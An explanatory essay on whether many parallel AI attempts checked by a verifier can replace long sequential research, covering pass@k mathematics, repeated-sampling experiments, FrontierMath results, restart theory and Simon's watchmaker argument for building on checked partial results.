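# Can many parallel AI attempts replace years of work on one problem?

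## What is being compared

A mathematician may work on a hard conjecture for years. She might settle a special case in the first year, later find out why that method goes no further, and finally use both discoveries in an argument that works. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write ten thousand attempted proofs of the same conjecture in a day, each starting from only its statement. Nearly all of them, perhaps all, will be wrong, but software can often reject the wrong ones, and one correct proof is enough.

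AI researchers are still debating whether many parallel attempts can replace years of connected work, and people in the debate often have different set-ups in mind. Most of the examples come from mathematics because it has the best tools for telling right answers from wrong ones. But the question also applies wherever else people can check a candidate answer, including programming and the parts of science that have good data for testing ideas.

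### Attempts and checkers

An attempt (also called a "sample") is one complete try at a problem by a model, started afresh. Someone who pastes the same olympiad problem into eight new chat windows gets eight attempts. The answers will differ because a model writes one token at a time and picks each token partly at random. A token is roughly a word (Shurui Liu, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). The attempts are independent if none of them sees the others' work.

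An attempt, by this definition, need not be short. Rethlas, a proving system that Liu describes, took 4 hours and 59 minutes to find a counterexample to a conjecture about matroids (combinatorial structures that abstract the idea of linear independence). Rethlas runs two agents in a loop, each a model with software that lets it search, run code and keep notes. One agent drafts an argument, and the other reviews it and sends it back for revision. A fresh attempt can therefore include many steps of work, and the dispute is about how to divide a given amount of computing. Ten thousand hours can go to ten thousand one-hour attempts or to a single line of work that runs the whole time.

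A checker, or verifier, distinguishes correct attempts from wrong ones. A few test lists are usually enough to check a program that sorts lists. For a proof, the checker can be Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically tests whether a formally written proof establishes its formal statement. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude and published it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any person can read. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and a day later declared "full confidence" in the proof. Lean checks the proof only against its formal statement, so someone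 still has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched the theorem against the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

Where there is no test or formal proof, the checker is another model or a human referee, and both make mistakes. Liu and two co-authors put an early draft of their AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, through twelve rounds of checking by some of the strongest models of late 2026. The models found no errors, but OSVerify, a checking system from Liu's circle of collaborators, then found one.

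Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a puzzle one time in ten, its pass@10 on that puzzle is about 65%, by the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Researchers often average pass@k over a set of problems and tend to call the result coverage. Best-of-n is a procedure that makes n attempts and submits the one a checker ranks highest. A column in Scientific American, *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, compared it to several students who work alone, then meet, pick the best solution and submit only that one.

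Pass@k and the success rate of best-of-n agree only if the checker is perfect. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports an experiment on competitive programming in which eight attempts included a correct program about 54% of the time. When a model judged each program once and then chose one of the eight, its choice was correct about 43% of the time. Judging each program eight times raised this to about 48%, so in about 6% of all cases the model still chose a wrong program when a correct one was available.

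In sequential work, each step uses the results of earlier steps. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) compares it with best-of-n search for agents that write software patches. Best-of-n search makes n separate patches and keeps the one with the highest score. Refinement search, the sequential method, starts each new patch from the best patch so far and the checker's explanation of why that patch failed. The new patch replaces the best one only if it scores higher.

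Coordinated agents are many model instances that work at the same time and exchange intermediate results. Liu's example is Danus, another system he helped to build, which is organised like a research group. One agent plans and hands out work, several workers each try to prove a small claim, and a new instance of the checker judges each claim. Claims that pass go into a shared graph of facts that all the workers can use. On one problem about matroids, seven workers ran for about five days and produced 3,157 verified facts, in chains up to 54 facts deep.

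### Three designs that go by one name

Public debate conflates three ways of using many model instances. In one, all the instances attempt the same problem independently and a checker keeps any attempts that succeed. "Parallel sampling" properly refers to this design, since a sample is a draw from a fixed distribution, here the range of answers that one model gives to one question. Researchers use the phrase this way, and *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts it with sequential sampling, in which the model can see its earlier answers. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) call the parallel design "parallel scaling" in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*.

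A sweep spreads the attempts over many problems, in the simplest case one attempt each. In a March 2026 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, *Terence Tao*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that an AI tool succeeds perhaps 1% or 2% of the time on any given problem from the long list that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left open. At that rate, a sweep over a thousand such problems would solve ten or twenty, which is a real achievement and makes for good headlines.

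The 1% success rate, measured with one attempt per problem, does not show whether more attempts would help. If the tool had a 1% chance on every problem, about 460 independent attempts at any one of them would solve it with 99% probability. But if one problem in a hundred is easy for the tool and the other ninety-nine are out of its reach, the sweep would still give 1%, and 460 attempts at one of the ninety-nine would all fail. Tao's description is closer to the second case. He compares the problems to a mountain range in the dark, with walls of every height, and the AI tools to machines that can jump two metres. The machines clear all the low walls quickly and then find no more that they can clear.

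In the remaining design, coordinated agents work on one problem. Examples are Danus and the large swarm of agents that OpenAI used to attack the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026. Each agent's work depends on what the others have found, so their attempts are not independent and the formula for pass@k does not apply. Liu describes the hope behind such systems by suggesting that ten people with an IQ of 140, in a well-designed collaboration, might match one person with an IQ of 400.

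Some systems fall between these categories. Rance and colleagues describe one called recursive self-aggregation, which keeps a dozen answers and shows the model a few of them, chosen at random, before it writes each new one. Because findings pass between answers, it is closer to Danus than to parallel sampling. The word "parallel" is also ambiguous. *Native Parallel Reasoner* (2025) uses it both for trying several whole strategies on one problem and for splitting one problem into pieces that the model works on at the same time. Only trying several strategies resembles making independent attempts.

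### What depth consists of

Breadth is the number of attempts or starting points, and it matters whether they go to one problem or to many. Depth is the length of a chain of results on a single problem, each building on earlier ones. People usually mean more than this when they say that years of research have depth, and an AI system can have some of those qualities without the others.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes proofs as long logical chains in which one broken link can bring down everything after it. But a long proof does not necessarily require a long effort. In principle, a model could write it all in a single attempt, and the checker would accept or reject it as a whole.

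Partial results can also be kept and built on. The companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, plots a running total of theorems over the roughly eleven days in which Claude translated the known proof into Lean. A theorem that Lean had accepted on the second day was still there on the ninth, and later theorems could rest on it. Because the proof was already known, this is an example of keeping results, not of finding new ones. Failures are worth keeping too, and Rethlas records the routes that did not work so that it does not spend computing on them again.

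Keeping partial results is hard because someone has to judge which ones are useful. Lean can certify that a lemma is true, but not that it is useful. In the Danus run, the final theorem needed only 499 of the 3,157 facts. Tao told Patel that mathematicians can judge a whole proof as a success or failure but have no comparable way to score partial progress, and that the AI tools he had seen were poor at finding intermediate stages worth aiming for.

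The last ingredient is a solver who changes by working. After five years on a conjecture, a mathematician has new techniques and a sense of what is likely to be true near the problem. A model that starts a new session keeps none of this from the session before, though by Tao's rough guess the old work may make up 0.001% of the training data for the next generation of models. Rance and colleagues' main distinction is that parallel methods search with a fixed model, while sequential methods are a kind of learning. This learning is modest, since the model's parameters stay the same and only the text in front of it changes. It is unclear whether good enough notes amount to a changed solver, and much of the disagreement about AI research probably comes from different intuitions about this.

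### Three meanings of "replace"

The claim that parallel attempts can replace years of work may mean that they can reach the same result, regardless of cost. One success establishes this for one problem, but a failure establishes much less because another thousand attempts might have succeeded. Whether the claim holds also depends on what counts as the result. IBTimes Australia reported that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a mathematician who wanted to know why the hypothesis is true does not yet have an explanation.

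A stricter reading is that they reach it with the same total effort. Researchers can test this fairly precisely when comparing AI methods. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark in which models write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct, compares N single attempts with N/15 chains of fifteen repairs each, so that both sides generate the same amount. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) gives parallel and sequential runs the same starting solution and the same token budget. Comparing a machine with a person is less exact. Money is about the closest common unit, since tokens and salaries can both be roughly converted into it.

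The claim may instead be about calendar time. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) uses separate budgets for total computing and waiting time. One counts all the tokens a method uses, and the other counts only those along the path to the final answer, as a stand-in for how long a user waits. Ten thousand one-hour attempts use ten thousand hours of computing but, with enough machines, finish in an hour. A chain of ten thousand one-hour steps uses the same amount of computing but takes about fourteen months, and extra machines can't shorten it because each step can't start until the one before it finishes. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians with AI help do in a day what once took them weeks or months. That is a claim about calendar time, and it doesn't establish how much total effort was involved.

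AI can replace years of human work without independent attempts replacing sequential work, and the Riemann hypothesis shows how easily the two claims are confused. The problem had been open for 167 years when Alpöge and an AI model produced a proof after months of work, so AI certainly saved calendar time. But the proof came from a sequence of steps, not from picking the best of ten thousand fresh attempts. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Alpöge gave a dated timeline of mathematical steps through October and November. He had also steered the project towards a promising approach.

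### The two positions

One position is that enough checked attempts will find whatever a long effort would. It starts from the formula: if a single attempt has any chance above zero, more attempts bring the chance of success as close to certainty as desired. On this view, the years a person spends are mostly search, and the finished proof leaves out the wrong turns. A model has also read much of the literature, so even a fresh attempt draws on a great deal of other people's work. Patel used the example of the astronomer Johannes Kepler, whom he called a "high-temperature LLM", meaning a language model set to choose its words more randomly. Kepler spent some twenty years trying out relationships between planetary orbits, musical notes and regular solids. Most were nonsense, but one was the law that relates a planet's period to its distance from the Sun. Patel argued that the random tries succeeded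 because Kepler could check them against Tycho Brahe's observations, and that a model with a comparable store of data could do the same.

The opposing position is that no number of fresh attempts will reach some results, because the decisive step becomes possible only after other steps. Tao said that AI tools repeatedly jump and fail, but cannot jump a little way, find a handhold, pull others up and jump again from there. He expected the Riemann hypothesis to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, and he doubted that one-shot attempts were the right approach to it. A single attempt at a problem of this sort has practically no chance of success, and making more attempts does not help. Checking can also reject a better idea before it is fully developed. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre and predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy,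 who had put the Earth there, so a checker that ranked theories by accuracy would have thrown out the better idea before Kepler could repair it with ellipses. Tao was speaking of the systems of early 2026, but the position is that such problems require accumulated progress, whether by people or AI, so a success by coordinated agents that build on one another's facts would support it.

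## How far independent attempts get

The argument for many parallel attempts rests on the pass@k formula, which takes only a few lines to derive for a single problem. How much those attempts help depends on the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which nobody knows in advance for an open problem.

### One problem

Suppose a model has the same chance p of solving a problem every time it tries. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, which gives

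pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.01 of being correct, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one correct one. The chance is below 100% because some batches of a hundred contain two or three correct attempts and others contain none. As long as the number of attempts is much smaller than 1/p, each extra attempt adds roughly p to the total chance, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles it. Past that point the returns shrink. An even chance takes about 0.69/p attempts, which is 69 when p is 0.01 and about 693,000 when p is one in a million.

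Whether 693,000 attempts are practical depends on the price and length of each one. At ten cents each, they cost about $69,000, which a university department could afford. If each one is a five-hour agent run, like the one in which Rethlas found its matroid counterexample, they take about 400 years of running time, or just under five months on a thousand machines. The formula also assumes a perfect checker. If p is one in a million and the checker passes one in a thousand wrong attempts, about a thousand wrong attempts pass for every right one.

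According to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), the term pass@k comes from HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems whose designers also gave an unbiased way to estimate it. Their estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that include at least one correct attempt. If one attempt out of ten was correct, half of the 252 ways to choose five attempts include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 0.1 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 41%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. The group-counting method only works for k up to the number of attempts made, so if a thousand attempts all failed, it gives zero for every k up to a thousand and no estimate for larger k.

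### Many problems

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues sampled models up to 10,000 times per problem on school and competition maths, programming contests and formal proofs in Lean. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the competition maths problems within 100 attempts, and to 98.4% within 10,000. With repeated attempts, Gemma-2B, an even smaller model, went from solving 0.02% of the programming contest problems to solving 7.1%. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from open-source software projects, each attempt was a whole agent run. Making 250 attempts per issue raised the share that one DeepSeek model solved from 15.9% to 56%, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

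Repeated attempts with a weaker model could also be cheaper than single attempts with a stronger one. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o, then a much stronger model, solved 24% for $39. Because a lucky guess can give the right numerical answer to a maths problem, Brown and colleagues also read 105 of the solutions with correct answers to the school problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them.

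These models are long out of date, but the shape of the curves still matters. Coverage often rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, over several orders of magnitude. Brown and colleagues fitted a power law in which the logarithm of coverage after k attempts is roughly a·k^b, for fitted constants a and b. The fit was good for most of their tasks but poor for Llama-3-8B on the Lean proofs.

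Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this is odd, because by the formula the failure rate on each problem should fall exponentially with k, far faster than a power law. They reanalysed Brown and colleagues' data for Pythia, a family of small research models, on 128 competition maths problems. They found that the failure rate fell exponentially on every problem, though the average over the set followed a power law.

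This happens because the problems differ in difficulty. After k attempts, a model has solved nearly all the problems whose chance of success per attempt, p, is well above 1/k, and almost none of those whose p is well below it. Making ten times as many attempts lowers that threshold by a factor of ten, so the gain depends on how many problems lie between the old threshold and the new one. If many problems have a tiny p, each tenfold increase solves more of them. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the unsolved share falls like k^(−b) for large k if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). When b is below 1, that density grows without limit as p approaches zero.

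So the smooth curve describes how many problems of each difficulty the set contains and isn't a law about any one of them. It does allow a rough estimate of the odds for a problem drawn from the same set. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, measured b at about 0.34 for a small Llama model on HumanEval. At that value, halving the unsolved share takes nearly eight times as many attempts. A problem still unsolved after n attempts has about a 21% chance of being solved in the next n, whether n is a hundred or ten thousand, as long as the curve holds. But an open problem in mathematics doesn't come from a set with a known curve, and people have usually picked it out because it is hard.

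### A mixed set, worked through

In a simple example, a third of the problems have p = 0.1, a third have p = 0.001 and a third have p = 0.

| Attempts per problem | Solved where p = 0.1 | Solved where p = 0.001 | Solved where p = 0 | Solved in the whole set | Formula applied to the average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0% | 22% | 29% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 37% | 97% |
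| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 0% | 54% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% | 100% |

The whole set reaches 67% at 10,000 attempts, and a million more add nothing. The entire rise from 37% comes from the middle third, which is fully solved by then. Someone who saw only the totals up to that point could mistake the rise for steady progress and expect it to continue.

The last column applies the formula to the average success rate of 3.4%, as if every problem were equally hard, and it is badly wrong from 100 attempts on. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that this shortcut always overestimates pass@k. Pass@k rises more slowly as the success rate p grows, so a mix of easy and hopeless problems scores lower than a set of equally hard problems with the same average p.

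Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, describe the same shortfall as correlation. Two attempts at one randomly chosen problem tend to succeed or fail together because they face the same difficulty. In Brown and colleagues' maths data, the correlation ranges from 0.41 to 0.61. Bay and Yearick prove that the formula with the average p gives an upper bound, reached only if the correlation is zero. They also show that at a correlation of about 0.5, ten thousand attempts at one problem give as much information about a model's average score as two independent observations. Further attempts can still find a solution, even though they add little information about the average score.

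Attempts at a single problem can also be correlated if they share more than the question. Suppose a team of agents starts from a common plan. Half the time the plan is sound and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and half the time the plan is hopeless. The average chance per attempt is 5%, so the formula gives a chance of over 99% for a hundred attempts. The real chance is about 50%, because all hundred attempts fail when the plan is hopeless. Bay and Yearick looked for this kind of dependence in five separate sessions of a very small Llama model on 500 competition problems and found almost none (a correlation of 0.0007). But those sessions only resampled from a fixed prompt. Agents that read the same notes, or the same mistaken paper, could well behave like the team in the example. The obvious remedy is for each agent to draw up its own plan.

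### Problems with no chance

Strictly speaking, p is never zero. Brown and colleagues remark that a model which gives every possible text some probability will eventually write any proof. But a model that chose each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a given 2,000-token proof once in 10^10,000 tries, so "no chance" means a chance too small for any budget. The experiments contain clear cases of this. For example, the Pythia models solved none of the programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts each, which Brown and colleagues attribute to training data with less code in it.

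The best test on hard mathematics comes from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). Epoch AI is a research organisation, and FrontierMath is its collection of difficult problems whose answers a program can check. In one run over 290 of these problems, GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, solved 29%. After 32 runs, it had solved 46% at least once. The gain from doubling the number of runs fell from 5.4 percentage points (one run to two) to 1.5 (16 runs to 32). Epoch AI then picked ten problems at random from those that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them in a hundred more runs on each.

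For each of those ten problems, 132 failures in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, a p above about 2%, but they don't establish that p = 0. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem that takes ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. Its p is about one in a thousand, so it has an even chance of being solved within 709 attempts and an 88% chance of remaining unsolved after 132. The ten problems were chosen at random, so if problems with p around 5% had been common among the unsolved ones, at least one attempt would almost certainly have succeeded. The experiment therefore shows that few of the unsolved problems had a p that high.

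Other solvers got further. Together, all the models and runs that Epoch AI had on file solved 57% of the problems at least once. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system had, probably because it was the only one that could search the web. GPT-5 solved only one such problem in 32 runs. Here a new tool did more than many repetitions, because the number of attempts needed is proportional to 1/p. Raising p from one in a million to one in a thousand helps as much as a thousandfold increase in computing.

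Better models also raise the ceiling on what repeated attempts can solve, and the ceiling GPT-5 reached in 2025 was specific to that model. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten runs of GPT-5.4 solved 38% of Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, including a problem that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro solved another, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. Models released since then have gone much further. For someone with a fixed budget and a problem that the current model fails at, waiting a year for a better model may work better than making a thousand more attempts.

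### Choosing an answer without a checker

A problem counts towards coverage if any attempt at it is correct, but someone still has to find the correct attempt. Where there was no automatic checker, Brown and colleagues tried the usual substitutes of taking the most common answer and picking the attempt a second model scored highest. On the competition maths problems, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the accuracy of the best of these methods from 40.5% to 41.4%, while coverage rose by more than 15 percentage points.

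Bay and Yearick explain why voting stops improving. As the number of attempts grows, the most common answer converges on the model's own most likely answer, whether or not that is correct. Suppose a model answers 12, which is wrong, 40% of the time and 15, which is correct, 30% of the time, with the rest scattered. With ten attempts, 15 still wins the vote fairly often. With a thousand, it almost never does, even though about 300 of the answers are correct.

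The results depend on the model and the problems. For Llama-3-8B on school maths, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) reached 100%, while voting levelled off at 87%. For the very small Llama model on competition maths, coverage reached 88% after 256 attempts, while voting reached 45% by about the 64th attempt and hardly changed afterwards. That model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so voting did better than a strict majority rule would have. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so a correct answer can win with less than half the votes.

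A conjecture is either true or false, so when attempts vote on it, all the wrong votes go to the same answer. Asking one model about an open conjecture ten thousand times gives a precise measure of which answer that model tends to give, but doesn't establish whether that answer is correct.

### A fixed budget over many problems

People often have a long list of problems and a limited budget, and don't care which ones they solve. Meir and colleagues worked out how to spend such a budget. The plain approach, which they call solve-to-completion, is to keep trying one problem until it is solved and then move on to the next. Their method, Reset-and-Discard, tries each problem once, drops the solved ones, and repeats with the rest.

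In a mixed set with 100 problems of each kind in random order, solve-to-completion solves about two problems on average before it reaches one with p = 0, and then it spends the rest of the budget there. Reset-and-Discard solves about ten problems in the first round of 300 attempts and about 110 in total after a hundred rounds, or about 20,500 attempts.

Meir and colleagues prove that no way of distributing independent attempts does better on average than always trying the unsolved problem with the fewest failures. This holds for any mix of difficulties, if nobody knows beforehand which problems are hard. Each failure makes it more likely that a problem is hard, so the next attempt has a better chance on a problem with fewer failures. On SWE-bench Lite, the method reached the same coverage as solve-to-completion with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

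Solve-to-completion is a weak baseline, since few people would spend a whole budget on the first problem they couldn't solve. Given enough attempts, both methods reach the same coverage on a finite list, so Reset-and-Discard solves the easy problems sooner but doesn't make the hard ones any easier. The proof covers only attempts that don't learn from one another, though in preliminary tests Reset-and-Discard also beat a model that was shown its previous wrong answer and asked to try again.

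In the dispute about breadth, the result is a good argument for sweeps. A company that wants to solve as many problems as possible for its money should make a few attempts at each of many problems. That strategy isn't available to a mathematician who wants to prove one particular theorem.

### Many short runs or one long one

Anyone working on a single problem must still choose how long to run each attempt. The theory of restarts deals with this choice and contains the strongest theoretical argument for breadth. It began with Las Vegas algorithms, which are randomised programs that always return a correct answer but take an unpredictable amount of time.

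Suppose a program finishes in one hour if it makes a lucky early choice, which happens 10% of the time, and otherwise takes 1,000 hours. Its average running time is about 900 hours. Stopping it after an hour and starting afresh until one run finishes cuts the average to ten hours. The runs share no information, so they could also run in parallel on many machines, using about the same total computing and finishing much sooner.

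Restarts help under an exact condition, which Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, takes from earlier work. Let T be the running time of a fresh run. When T has a finite average, restarts shorten the expected time if and only if there is some time t for which

E[T − t | T > t] > E[T].

Restarting a run that has gone on for time t without success helps when its expected remaining time is longer than the expected time for a fresh run. For example, if a run that has failed for an hour is expected to need 999 more hours, and a new run takes 900 on average, restarting saves time. If the average time for a run is infinite, as it is for some power laws, restarting always helps, provided that a run has some chance of finishing before the cut-off.

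Running times with a heavy tail often meet this condition. A tail is heavy if the chance of a very long run falls off more slowly than exponentially. Lorenz cites studies that found heavy tails in programs for constraint satisfaction problems such as timetabling, where one bad early choice can send the search into an enormous dead end. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proves that restarts help whenever the tail is long, which is a stricter property than being heavy. Roughly, the longer a long-tailed run has gone on, the smaller its chance of finishing in the next minute, and that chance falls towards zero. Restarts can also help without a long tail, as in the example above, where no run exceeds 1,000 hours.

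If the chance of finishing in the next minute never changes, running times are exponentially distributed and restarts make no difference. If running times are spread evenly over a fixed range, restarts make the average time longer. For log-normal times, which are common in practice, Lorenz proves that restarting after some cut-off always helps, but the gain is negligible unless the spread is large.

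The size of the gain also depends on choosing the cut-off well. According to Lorenz, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman showed in 1993 that when the distribution of running times is known, the best policy is to use the same cut-off for every run. For some distributions the best cut-off is infinite, which means never restarting. For an unknown distribution, they gave a universal schedule with runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its expected time exceeds the optimum by at most a logarithmic factor. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) notes that this factor can still make the schedule slower than never restarting, for instance when every run takes the same time. A bad fixed cut-off can be far worse. If the lucky runs in the example needed 61 minutes, restarting after an hour would mean never finishing.

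The theory applies to AI attempts if they are independent draws from the same distribution, a checker can recognise success, and abandoned attempts produce nothing that later ones can use. If attempts of t hours each succeed with probability p(t), they take at most t/p(t) hours per success on average. Shorter attempts need less total time if p(t) grows more slowly than t, and longer ones need less if it grows faster. For example, one-hour attempts with a 0.1% chance of success take about 1,000 hours per success, while hundred-hour attempts with a 20% chance take at most 500.

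Research on a hard problem may well follow the second pattern. Suppose every run must spend ten hours reconstructing what is already known before it can succeed, and then has the same small chance of success in each further hour. A run that has finished those ten hours is always ahead of a fresh one, so by Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman's criterion the best policy is never to restart. Ten thousand parallel runs would together spend 100,000 hours on the same groundwork.

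## Why building on partial results can be exponentially cheaper

Each run that repeats the groundwork wastes the same number of hours on it. But when a run has to get several uncertain steps right in a row and loses everything at the first mistake, the total waste grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) explains the advantage of building on partial results with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both build watches of about 1,000 parts, and both have to stop whenever a customer phones. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start over. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When a call interrupts him, he loses only his work on the current unit.

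Simon assumed a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a part. Tempus then finishes only 44 of every million watches he starts. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but he finishes about nine in ten of the assemblies he starts. Simon concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

The true ratio is about half that. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for computer science students at MIT, gives the correct calculation. If a call comes with chance p per part, adding one part takes T = 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and before each try Tempus has to rebuild everything that came earlier. So the expected number of steps for k parts is

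S(k) = T + T·S(k − 1), with S(0) = 0.

For p = 0.01, this gives 2,316,257 steps for Tempus and 1,174 for Hora, a ratio of 1,973. Simon compared only the parts that each call destroys, about 100 for Tempus and five for Hora. His comparison leaves out most of the work in the assemblies that Hora finishes without a call.

Hora's method saves a larger share of the work on longer jobs. By the same formula, a watch of 100 parts would take Tempus 173 steps and Hora 116, a saving of about a third. At 1,000 parts, Hora's method saves nearly all of the work.

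Simon thought the story also applied to proofs. He described the search for a proof as a walk through a maze, in which people try many paths and drop most of them. A partial result they can recognise as progress serves the same purpose as Hora's ten-part unit. His other example is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, he can set the dials one at a time and needs about 500 tries.

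### The same arithmetic for a research problem

Suppose a result takes m steps in a fixed order, and each try at the next step succeeds with chance q. If a checker can judge only the complete result, the solver has to write out all m steps in each attempt. A complete attempt succeeds with chance q^m, so the solver needs 1/q^m attempts on average. If a checker can recognise each correct step, the solver keeps it and moves on, which takes an average of 1/q tries per step and m/q in total.

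With m = 5 steps and a q = 0.1 chance of success at each, solving the problem takes an average of 100,000 complete attempts (500,000 steps) if every attempt starts from scratch, but only 50 tries at single steps if each success is saved and built on. A sixth step would raise these averages to a million attempts and 60 tries.

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, derive both expressions for a language model that reasons step by step. Their q is the chance that the model picks the right next skill times the chance that it applies the skill correctly. They also give the chance of finishing within a limited number of tries. In the example, a solver who keeps correct steps has a 57% chance of finishing within 50 tries and a 98% chance within 100. Ten complete attempts without step checks also take 50 steps, but the chance that at least one succeeds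 is 0.01%.

The checks don't have to follow every step. If a checker can confirm progress only after the third step and at the end, the solver needs about 1,000 attempts at the first three steps and 100 at the last two, or 3,200 steps in all. The longest stretch without a check accounts for nearly all of those steps.

The saving comes from keeping checked steps, which a group of agents can do as well as a single solver. Ten agents could all try the next step at once, keep a correct version if any of them finds one, and then move on together. In the example, this takes about 77 tries instead of 50, because sometimes several agents find the same step. But it takes only about eight rounds, so the group finishes much sooner.

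Real attempts can also succeed more often than q^m suggests, because a model can check its own steps within a single attempt and go back when it notices a mistake. The full gap between 500,000 and 50 applies only where the model can't tell by itself whether a step is right.

### Checks that let mistakes through

In the model, the check between steps is perfect. Suppose the checker accepts every correct step but also 5% of the wrong ones. In a hundred tries at a step with q = 0.1, it accepts on average ten correct tries and 4.5 of the ninety wrong ones. Only about 69% of accepted steps are correct, so all five steps of a finished five-step chain are correct about 16% of the time.

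With a reliable check at the end, this still takes only about 220 tries, because finishing a chain takes about 34 and the solver needs six or seven finished chains to get a sound one. But the number of tries again grows exponentially with the number of steps, though at a slower rate. With 20 steps, only about one finished chain in 1,700 is sound, and the expected number of tries is around 230,000, compared with 200 for a perfect checker.

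Checking every step twice would let through only 0.25% of wrong steps if the two checks made independent mistakes, and about 64% of the 20-step chains would then be sound. But similar models probably make many of the same mistakes. All twelve rounds of model checks on Liu's draft about the Manin constant missed the same error. For proofs, Lean removes most of this problem once someone has written the steps formally.

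Even a perfect check that a fact is true may not show whether it helps solve the problem. The safe's click shows both, but in the Danus run only about one verified fact in six went into the final theorem. Doing six times the necessary work is tolerable if the ratio stays the same for longer arguments. But Danus solved that problem, and nobody knows how many true but useless facts such a system would accumulate on a problem it can't solve.

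### One long chain against many short ones

The success rates in the m-step model are assumptions. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) looked for a task on which they could both prove and measure the gap between one long chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer) and many short ones.

Mirtaheri and colleagues give the model a list of links between numbered nodes, in random order and with random numbering. The network consists of two separate pieces of identical shape. The model has to say which of two candidate nodes, t1 or t2, is in the same piece as a starting node s. Exactly one of them is, so a guess is right half the time. A correct answer always has a short proof, which is a route from s to the candidate. The researchers avoided the simpler question of whether two nodes are connected because, if they aren't, there is no route to show.

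In the simplest version, the two pieces are plain lines of L nodes. Mirtaheri and colleagues' theoretical analysis replaces the model with a solver that learns about the network only by querying one node at a time for its neighbours. They assume that the number of queries grows at most in proportion to the length of the chain of thought. Starting at s and following the line takes L − 1 queries and always gives the right answer. A solver limited to (L − 2)/2 queries is right exactly half the time, whatever its strategy, because somewhere along the two lines there is a stretch it hasn't queried, and swapping the far ends there would change nothing it has seen. For lines of 20 nodes, 19 queries guarantee the answer, but nine are no better than a coin flip, so a vote among many nine-query solvers only combines guesses.

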